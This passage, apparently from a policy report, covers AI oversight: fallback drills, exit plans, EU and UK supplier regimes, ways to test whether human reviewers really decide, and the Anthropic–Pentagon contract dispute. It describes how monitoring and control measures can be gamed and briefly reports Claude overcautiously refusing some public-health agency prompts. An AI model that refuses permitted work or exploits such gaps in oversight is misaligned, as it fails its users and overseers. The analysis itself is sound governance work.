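For services that can't pause, fallback drills seem the most valuable proposed remedy, because they preserve staff skills and show how much harm a shutdown would do. An operator can run one control room by hand for a quiet hour, or use a simulator where a live drill would be dangerous. CISA and its partners suggest that staff learn to check AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings or their own senses. Drills cost money every year and show no benefit until something fails, so operators under pressure to save money will tend to drop them unless a regulator asks for the results.

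An exit plan sets out how an organisation would leave a supplier. In October 2026 the FCA told firms to stress-test their AI, keep fallback options and understand how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). An exit plan protects a customer if its supplier withdraws or the two fall out, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did. But only a minority of the firms in the British survey had tested their plans. Replacing a model is harder than moving files to another cloud, because a new model may answer the same question differently. Only 24% of firms said they relied on deep technical understanding of the AI they bought, compared with 77% for the AI they built. A bank that doesn't know why its current model refuses a payment will struggle to tell whether a replacement refuses the right ones. The most convincing test of an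 exit plan would be to send a small share of real work to the alternative throughout the year.

Limits on concentration would reduce the damage from a single failure. If no supplier could serve more than 30% of a country's banks, a regulator could order any one supplier's model out of service and most banks would carry on. Regulators would need to set the limit, because a bank can't see how much other banks depend on the same supplier. However, a cap could easily fail without anyone intending it, because competing products may run on the same underlying model or in the same data centre. It might also push banks towards smaller, less secure suppliers. Requiring each bank to have a second supplier ready for its most critical functions seems more practical, although both suppliers would still need to be checked for a shared model or cloud.

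Withdrawing a system in stages suits faults that cause harm slowly. A regulator might first forbid new uses of the system, then take it out of the decisions where mistakes do the most damage, and then remove it region by region while staff get back into practice. Australia did some of this without planning to, when it stopped raising new debts in November 2019 and announced refunds for old ones six months later. Knight Capital was losing $10 million a minute, so withdrawal in stages would have been ruinous. An operator therefore needs a way to stop a system in seconds as well as a plan for phasing it out.

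### The regimes for critical suppliers

The EU and Britain have both given financial regulators some authority over banks' suppliers as well as the banks themselves. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit strategies for services that support critical functions. It also lets the European supervisory authorities designate critical technology suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. The authorities designated the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models.

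If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service or end their contracts with it. The regulators must give the firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. The order applies to the supplier's customers, and it is credible only if those plans work.

British regulators can impose rules directly on suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical, require them to test how they would cope with disruption, and prohibit them from serving financial firms. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and Parliament's Treasury Committee complained about the delay. Banning a large cloud provider would shut down many of the banks the ban was meant to protect, so regulators would almost certainly never do it at short notice.

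Both regimes are probably more useful for letting regulators demand information and testing than for letting them stop a service. They cover only suppliers to the financial sector, so an AI company that sold the same model to every water company in Britain would fall outside them unless it also supplied financial firms.

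## How an authority can tell whether a person decided

A doctor who clicks "confirm" without opening a patient's file leaves the same signature as one who spends ten minutes reading it. Baum and Laux would class both doctors as in the loop, however routine the sign-off is, but they do not treat being in the loop as proof of effective oversight.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability for language-model applications, uses the term "substantive review" only for work in which the reviewer questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning. An inspector can check whether working conditions allowed this questioning and whether it left traces, such as an opened file or a corrected error, though nobody can inspect the questioning directly.

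### What an inspector can measure

| Measure | What it can reveal | How an organisation can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Staff leave files open while doing something else |
| Caseload | Too few staff hours for the work | Managers count people who rarely review |
| Rate and pattern of overrides | Reviewers who never disagree, or disagree only on cheap cases | Managers set a quota, or quietly reverse the overrides later |
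| Access to underlying data | Reviewers who saw only the machine's summary | Staff click through the file without reading it |
| Authority to refuse | Overrides that did not stand, or that cost the reviewer a bonus | A written policy grants authority that managers punish people for using |
| Results on planted errors | The share of errors that reviewers catch | Managers warn staff, or plant only obvious errors |

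Caseload is the easiest thing to check. Suppose 10 reviewers at an insurer each work 8 hours and together sign 20,000 refusals in a day. They have an average of at most 14.4 seconds for each case. If a competent reviewer needs five minutes to read a file, the team could have read at most 960 files, less than 5% of the total.

The inspector needs only the staff rota and the number of cases, which are harder to falsify than a log of viewing times. The insurer might reply that its reviewers read the difficult files and passed the easy ones. If they spent five minutes on each of 500 difficult files, they had about seven seconds for each of the other 19,500. The insurer would then have to explain who picked the 500, because if the model did, it also decided which patients got a proper review.

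This calculation can show that reviewers lacked time, but not whether they used the time they had. Overrides are better evidence of that. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That claim is fair after many cases but too strong after a few. If the machine is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who has seen 50 cases has a 61% chance of having met no errors. After 1,000 cases, even a reviewer who catches only 40% of errors has less than a 2% chance of having overridden nothing.

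*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high override rate does not prove good review either. The doctor in the earlier calculation overturned 39 of 1,000 refusals and was right in 20 cases. A colleague who overturned 39 at random would have the same override rate but would be right in only two. The inspector has to reopen the files to tell the two doctors apart.

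The inspector should also reopen files where the reviewer agreed with the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of these and requiring reviewers to record a reason whether they agree or disagree. But reviewers can enter stock phrases, and a language model can now write a plausible reason in seconds. A reason is more convincing if it mentions something that was in the file but not in the machine's summary.

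*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, gives a rule of thumb for sample size. An auditor who checks about 3/q randomly chosen cases and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below q. For a limit of 1%, that means about 300 cases. But a sample without errors doesn't show that the reviewers contributed anything, because the model may have been accurate without them.

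The same study supports checking whether reviewers opened the evidence. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. In the 16 reviews that let a wrong figure through, they had looked up no such line. When the instructions gave the drafting system's error rate as 3% but the true rate was 30%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When the instructions gave the true rate, they looked something up in every review. The experiment did not test how people miss rare errors, so its figures may not carry over to human staff. Even so, an inspector could usefully ask what an employer tells its reviewers about the software's accuracy.

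Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a regulator is no better able than a client to verify a reviewer's ability to override. Both can see that the company appointed and trained someone, but that is poor evidence of ability. Inspectors can partly solve this problem by planting errors. If an inspector adds 100 wrong refusals to an insurer's queue and reviewers catch 40, the true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The inspector should choose the cases, because the insurer has a reason to choose easy ones, and must intercept any wrong refusals before they reach patients. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which leaves a record they can't have copied from the machine.

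### Where a rule can take effect

These measurements matter only if somebody can act on them. The table compares nine points at which a rule can take effect.

| Point | Who acts | What they must show | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | The supplier, or the agency that wants the system | That the system and its planned oversight work | Little evidence, since few rules require a test of the reviewers |
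| Logging | The organisation that uses the system | Nothing at first, but others can use the records later | Cigna's own records revealed the 1.2-second average |
| Audit | A regulator or outside auditor | That practice departs from the rule | Depends heavily on how hard the auditor looks |
| Incident report | The supplier or operator | That a serious event occurred and the system probably contributed | Has exposed failures, but relies on honest reporting |
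| Fine | A regulator or court | A breach of a specific duty | Companies have paid, and some have broken the rules again |
| Civil liability | The injured person | Harm, and a defect or fault that caused it | Detroit paid Robert Williams and changed its rules |
| Exclusion of evidence | The defendant | That police obtained the evidence unlawfully | A few rulings |
| Individual appeal | The person affected | That the decision in their own case was wrong | American insurers reverse most appealed refusals, but few patients appeal |
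| Whistleblower protection | An employee | Reasonable grounds for believing the report | Insiders supplied much of the evidence about Cigna and Lavender |

Most of the other points depend on logging. If the log records only that a doctor pressed "confirm", the auditor, the patient's lawyer and the court have only her sign-off as evidence. A useful log would record which documents she opened, for how long, what she decided and whether a manager later changed it. Such a log would also let her employer watch her closely all day.

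New York City's law on hiring software shows how much the findings can depend on who does the checking. Since July 2023 the law has required employers to obtain independent bias audits of such software. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints. Few job applicants know that software rejected them, so a regulator that waits for complaints will probably receive few.

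Incident reports have the opposite weakness, because the organisation that writes them knows the facts but may hide them. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise's report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. Video from the car contradicted the report, and California suspended the company's permits. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The reporting rule worked in the end because there was independent evidence to check the report against.

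Fines can become a running cost for a company that keeps breaking the rules. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021 over the way its software managed riders, and €5 million in 2024 after finding more violations.

Excluding evidence takes away what police gained by breaking a rule. In January 2025 an Ohio judge threw out the results of a search in a murder case because police had not disclosed that their warrant was based on a face recognition match. Prosecutors appealed. The remedy gives officers a strong reason to find other evidence, but it helps only defendants who learn of the match and contest the charge, not people whom police release after a night in a cell. It may also free someone who is guilty.

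An appeal can correct one case without changing the system, as Robodebt showed. *Just AI Governance* advises against judging an appeal procedure by the number of appeals, because people may not know about the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. An inspector should also look at how long appeals take, how many succeed, whether the same errors recur and whether a different person re-examines the case.

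A whistleblower can report things that logs don't record, such as a manager's spoken instruction to agree with the model. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. If an employer dismisses someone for whom these protections apply, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. Whistleblowing may be the easiest way to detect token review, because reviewers know whether they read the files.

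### Enforcement of the EU AI Act

The AI Act leaves most enforcement to national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that already checks product safety. Financial supervisors normally do this for banks, and data protection authorities for biometric systems that police use. The authorities can demand documents, test systems and order companies to correct or withdraw them, although a withdrawal order is hard to use against an essential service. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain under Article 85 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*). The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a ruling.

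The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave more of this work to the European Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, the Office has exclusive power over AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on. It can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. If a national authority asks it to act on such a system, it has four months to say whether it will. Other companies that use the system remain under national supervision. If an employer buys a hiring assistant from the company that made the underlying model, the AI Office would normally check whether the assistant lets people override it, and a national authority would check whether the employer's staff ever do. A case about whether human review was only a formality could require evidence from both authorities.

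INNOQ's *Article 99* summarises the maximum fines, which for larger companies are the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover:

- €35 million or 7% for using AI in a way that the Act prohibits;
- €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, including those on human oversight;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information.

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for appointing untrained overseers, but only €20 million for misleading an inspector about them. The employer may therefore decide that lying is worth the risk if it is likely to prevent the authority from proving the breach. An authority can reduce this incentive by gathering evidence the employer does not control, such as the results of planted errors.

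Member states write the detailed penalty rules. In some states courts impose the fines, according to *Article 99 Penalties*, and each state must report its fines to the Commission every year. States also decide whether, and how much, their own public authorities can be fined, so a police force might avoid a fine that an insurer would have to pay for breaking the same rule.

Human oversight has not yet been tested under the Act, because the duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators explained that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. The Act's prohibitions and the fines for breaking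 them already apply.

Even in December 2027, many systems will be exempt from the new duties. If a company lawfully sold one unit of a system before a cut-off date, the same type and model can stay on the market without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A private employer could therefore use an old hiring tool for years without anyone having to show that the people overseeing it can do their job.

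Once the duties apply, most suppliers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance. The required logs will also give little evidence of whether a person decided. The Act expressly requires the system to record who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, and even then it does not require a record of how long that person spent reviewing the result.

### Adding a reviewer to avoid the rules

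A company might try to escape these duties by adding a person who signs off on the output. Bauer reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as blocking this when the person cannot actually overturn the output. The text the Commission published in May 2026 goes further, stating that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, because classification depends on the system's purpose. A hiring tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if an attentive manager overturns half its rankings. An authority can therefore classify the tool without first judging the quality of the review, which makes enforcement easier.

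The Act exempts systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. The human role can help show that a system's task is minor, but requiring human involvement is not enough to qualify for the exemption. Under the draft, software that shows a benefits officer the relevant law could qualify, but software that recommends a decision on a particular claim could not. A supplier also cannot gain the exemption by splitting a system into parts that each look minor, because the authority would assess them together. A listed system that profiles people, for example by predicting their reliability or performance at work, is always high-risk.

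The quality of review does matter for one exemption, which covers software that compares finished human decisions with past ones and flags those that look unusual. Before anyone changes a decision because of a flag, there must be "proper human review", which the draft explains as meaningful and comprehensive. The review must take account of what the original decision-maker considered, and the software must explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

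The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and suppliers classify their own systems. A supplier that claims an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, and an authority can penalise it for misclassifying the system (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*).

### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

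The directive makes that proof easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

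For decisions that a person signs, a more important rule may be that a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If defective software led an insurer to refuse the hip patient's rehabilitation and she suffered a lasting injury, the supplier could not pay her less by blaming the doctor who should have caught the error. This reduces the supplier's incentive to use the doctor as a moral crumple zone, although the supplier could still try to recover money from the insurer.

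The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover the loss of a job or a purely financial loss, such as one caused by a refused loan. A person whom police wrongly arrest would have to show medically recognised psychological harm. The directive applies to manufacturers, so an employer that bought sound software but supervised it badly would be liable only under other laws.

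Contracts could cover some of the rest. Bauer's preprint models a supplier that promises to keep people able to take over when its AI fails, and agrees to pay more than the client's actual loss if it breaks the promise. English courts will not enforce such a payment if it is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the client. In the model, courts recognise an interest in human backup only where guarantees already distinguish capable suppliers from less capable ones, and guarantees can do that only if people expect courts to enforce them. The market can therefore settle on either strong guarantees or ordinary compensation. The result assumes that a court would accept human backup as a legitimate interest, and Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has. He chose the model's values to fit legal sources and his own earlier work, and did not estimate them from cases.

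### Why military limits are harder to check

Arms inspectors have traditionally counted objects such as missiles and launchers, but they can't count autonomy this way because it can be a software setting. An army could switch off the approval step hours after an inspector found it on. Reading the source code would help only until the next update. Under the definition that states adopted in Geneva, an inspector might also need to see an officer's orders to know whether an attack counted as autonomous.

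Armies also have better reasons for secrecy than insurers do. An enemy that learned how a munition recognises a tank could disguise its tanks or make a bus look like a tank. The strike may destroy the evidence, and the other side usually controls the site. An outsider who sees a burnt vehicle can rarely tell whether a person or a program selected it.

The main legal check takes place inside each government. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that are party to the Protocol to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but only a small minority are known to carry out regular reviews. The United States has not joined, though its own policy requires legal reviews. The Protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, and they rarely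 do.

Even a careful legal review doesn't establish whether people control a weapon in practice. Lawyers may find that an army can use the weapon lawfully provided that trained operators check each target, but commanders are responsible for making sure that operators still do so months into a war. Software also makes it unclear when a weapon counts as new. If engineers retrain a drone to recognise a new type of vehicle, the old review may no longer cover what it does, but most armies don't have enough lawyers to review every small update.

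### Sealed logs and investigations

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to preserve evidence without immediately revealing it. An army would record each engagement, including the information the operator saw and the command to fire. It would keep the record secret but give a treaty organisation a "hash", a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. After a suspicious strike, the organisation could ask for the record and use the hash to check whether anyone had changed it.

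This would show that the record is the original, which an army's later statement cannot do. It would not reveal engagements the army never recorded, or show that an officer approved every target without looking. Investigators could still apply the caseload calculation to the recorded times, and a log of 400 approvals by one officer in an hour would be strong evidence against a claim of careful judgement. The proposal depends on governments agreeing to hand over records of their own possible crimes, and the texts negotiated in Geneva contain no similar provision.

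Independent investigation has a similar weakness. Additional Protocol I set up a permanent commission to investigate serious violations, but the commission normally needs the consent of the states involved. It carried out its first investigation only in 2017, after an explosion killed a paramedic on an international monitoring patrol in eastern Ukraine. National inquiries are more common, and some, such as the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, are frank. But the victims in that case were British aircrew, and a government has less reason to publish an equally frank account of a strike on foreign civilians.

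### National-security exemptions

Most of the civilian rules do not apply to national security. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Under the Act, a targeting program therefore needs no human oversight (Article 14), logs or registration, and nobody can be fined for using it badly.

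The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same face recognition software to an intelligence service and a police force, the Act still covers the police version. If a security service lends its own system to police for an ordinary murder inquiry, the Act covers that use too. This limit is hard to enforce because the organisation claiming the exemption also holds the evidence of how it used the system. The EU's highest court has held in surveillance cases that a government can't set EU law aside merely by invoking national security, but a court can examine the claim only after someone discovers the use.

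Other laws and treaties have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect national security. EU whistleblower law leaves states free to protect classified information, so an analyst who reports that people approve targets as a formality may commit a crime, while a doctor who reports the same practice at an insurer would be protected.

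Inspectors can check decisions that must stay secret from the public. In Britain, senior judges with access to secret material must approve many of the intelligence agencies' surveillance warrants, and inspectors later examine how the agencies used them. A government could let a similar body see targeting logs and caseloads and plant false targets in exercises, and publish only the body's conclusions. Foreign governments would have little reason to trust those conclusions, but commanders would know that somebody outside their chain of command might check how long their officers spent on each name on a target list.

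## Limits set by AI suppliers in their contracts

An AI supplier can also limit delegation by forbidding certain uses of its software in the sales contract. Such a condition can cover military systems that the AI Act exempts and outside inspectors never see. But it works only if the customer accepts it, and in 2026 the Pentagon refused to keep accepting the conditions set by Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

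### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

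That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

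Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers and would never let them hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Using the Act would have implied that Claude was indispensable, which conflicted with treating it as a danger.

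Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei and written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

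### What the California court decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures while the case continued. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching suppliers. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims:

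- The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment.
- It had given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond beforehand, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- The designation did not fit the statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. An open argument over contract terms is not sabotage. Hegseth had also skipped required steps, such as explaining to Congress which milder measures he had considered.
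- Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors all business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this.

Lin rejected a claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for some agencies that had not acted or had taken only interim steps.

The case was about retaliation and legal authority. Lin did not decide whether the military may use AI for autonomous weapons or to watch Americans, or whether Anthropic's limits were sensible. She said the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, so she would have had much less to object to if Hegseth had just ended the contract and bought from a competitor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

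### The ruling in Washington

Under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, Anthropic had to bring its challenge to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

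On 25 September a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute the panel applied covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority did not think the statute required a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority counted that as manipulating Claude's design. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

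Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", in a list that begins with "sabotage", should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Otherwise the government could designate any contractor that openly enforces terms officials dislike. According to National Law Review, the ruling could even apply to a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin relied on posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and on a risk assessment that cited the company's hostility in the press. The majority in Washington saw a contract dispute, because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating. A contract dispute is a plausible reason for removing Claude from the Pentagon's own systems. It explains much less well why agencies with no military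 role had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to end unrelated business, but those measures were before Lin and not the Washington panel.

The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but Lin's injunction still blocks the other designation and the accompanying measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

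Michael has not softened his position, and on 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic still insisted on when the talks failed, so he may have been referring to an earlier version of the terms.

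### What competitors agreed to

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge*. Extracts published by OpenAI allow "all lawful purposes" but say the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

The second half of that sentence removes much of the restriction in the first. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so the clause may add little to what Pentagon policy already forbids. Anthropic's limit would have applied regardless of that policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to today's rules, so a later change would not loosen it. It added that, as practical safeguards, its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and it would keep control of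 its own safety filters. However, a model in a data centre could still pick targets and send them to a drone as long as the radio link held. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

OpenAI's clause on surveillance is closer to what Anthropic wanted. After criticism, OpenAI announced in early March that it had added a ban on deliberately using its system to monitor Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers.

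Less is public about the other suppliers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly agreed in February 2026 to allow all lawful uses of its AI on classified systems. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April. According to press accounts, it includes a statement that Google's system is not intended for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also a statement that Google has no veto over lawful operations. If those accounts are right, Google cannot block a lawful operation that goes against the stated intention.

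### What a supplier can see and stop

A supplier can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse some requests, monitor how customers use it, and withdraw the service. How well these measures work depends mostly on where the model runs. A customer may use it on the supplier's servers, install it on a closed network, or hold the model's "weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

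| Means | Supplier's own servers | Closed or classified network | Customer holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier can look for breaches in its records | The terms apply, but the supplier may never learn of a breach | Same |
| Trained refusals | The supplier can adjust them at any time | They stay as they were at installation | The customer can retrain the model to remove them |
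| Monitoring | The supplier can scan requests and block some | The customer controls the records | None, unless the customer allows it |
| Withdrawal | The supplier can close the account | The supplier can refuse the next version, but the installed one keeps running | Same |

Claude Gov belongs in the middle column. According to Lin's order, it is undisputed that a monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it is installed. Michael's assessment had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. The Pentagon tests each version before installing it, but its lawyers argued that models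 are too opaque for tests to rule this out.

These facts helped Anthropic in court, but they also mean that the company had to trust the Pentagon to observe its two limits. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have found out from a journalist or a contractor, if at all. When an Anthropic executive did ask a Pentagon software contractor about Claude's use in an operation, the Pentagon cited the question as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection to the use.

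Of these limits, only the model's refusals work without the supplier's involvement, and they are crude. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A model also has only the information the user gives it, so if someone asks it to rank buildings by signs of military activity, it can't determine whether an analyst will study the list or a drone will act on it.

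A supplier that publishes a model's weights has even less control over its use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Meta called this unauthorised but had no way to recall the copy.

### Earlier refusals

In June 2020, after police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it, and Congress has still not passed one.

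The pauses had little effect on police because specialist companies kept selling to them. These included Clearview AI, whose software Fargo police allegedly used to identify Angela Lipps. The companies that paused sales drew attention to the problem, and their refusal to sell may have made it easier for cities and states to legislate. But the rule that now binds Detroit's police came from a lawsuit.

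In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was already relying on. The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had announced in May that a review found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it conducted a second review, using its own business records because it would not read the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the report.

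Microsoft could do this because the data was on its own servers, but it acted only after reporters told it where to look. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article, so the withdrawal probably did more to distance Microsoft from the surveillance than to stop it.

### Who should set the limits

The government objects to such limits on democratic grounds. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which he said belonged to the president and the American people. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. A supplier's limit might also be unworkable in combat, because an officer with ten seconds to save a ship could hardly phone the supplier for permission to make an exception. Michael claims that in December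 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to make such a call.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse a contract it dislikes, but a poor reason to punish the company offering it, since the Pentagon could buy from others, as Hegseth himself pointed out. Restricting AI to "lawful" uses is also a weaker limit than it sounds. The detailed American rules on autonomous weapons are the Pentagon's own, so it would be setting many of its own limits.

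Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. This objection would weaken if models improved, and Amodei accepted in a February statement that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove necessary for national defence. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers, often without a warrant. Much of people's protection comes from agencies having too few staff to read all these records. A model could combine them into a profile of nearly everyone, and a better model would do so more thoroughly, so this objection becomes stronger as the technology improves.

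The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in a joint court brief with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) and others, but it has argued that people's privacy should not depend on what a few companies decide. Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions under pressure before it refused to drop the last two, and a competitor was ready to take the work the same day.

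A supplier's refusal, like a soldier's, works as a check only if others refuse too. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies reached agreements with the Pentagon. The government's response may also discourage future refusals. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. However, the D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion since the designation. Anthropic, a large company with many other customers, could evidently afford to refuse, though Lin's injunction had shielded it from much of the damage. A small firm that sells mainly to the military probably could not afford to.

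A law such as the one Senator Slotkin has proposed would limit both uses, whichever company won the contract. It would also address the government's complaint, because elected legislators would set the limits.
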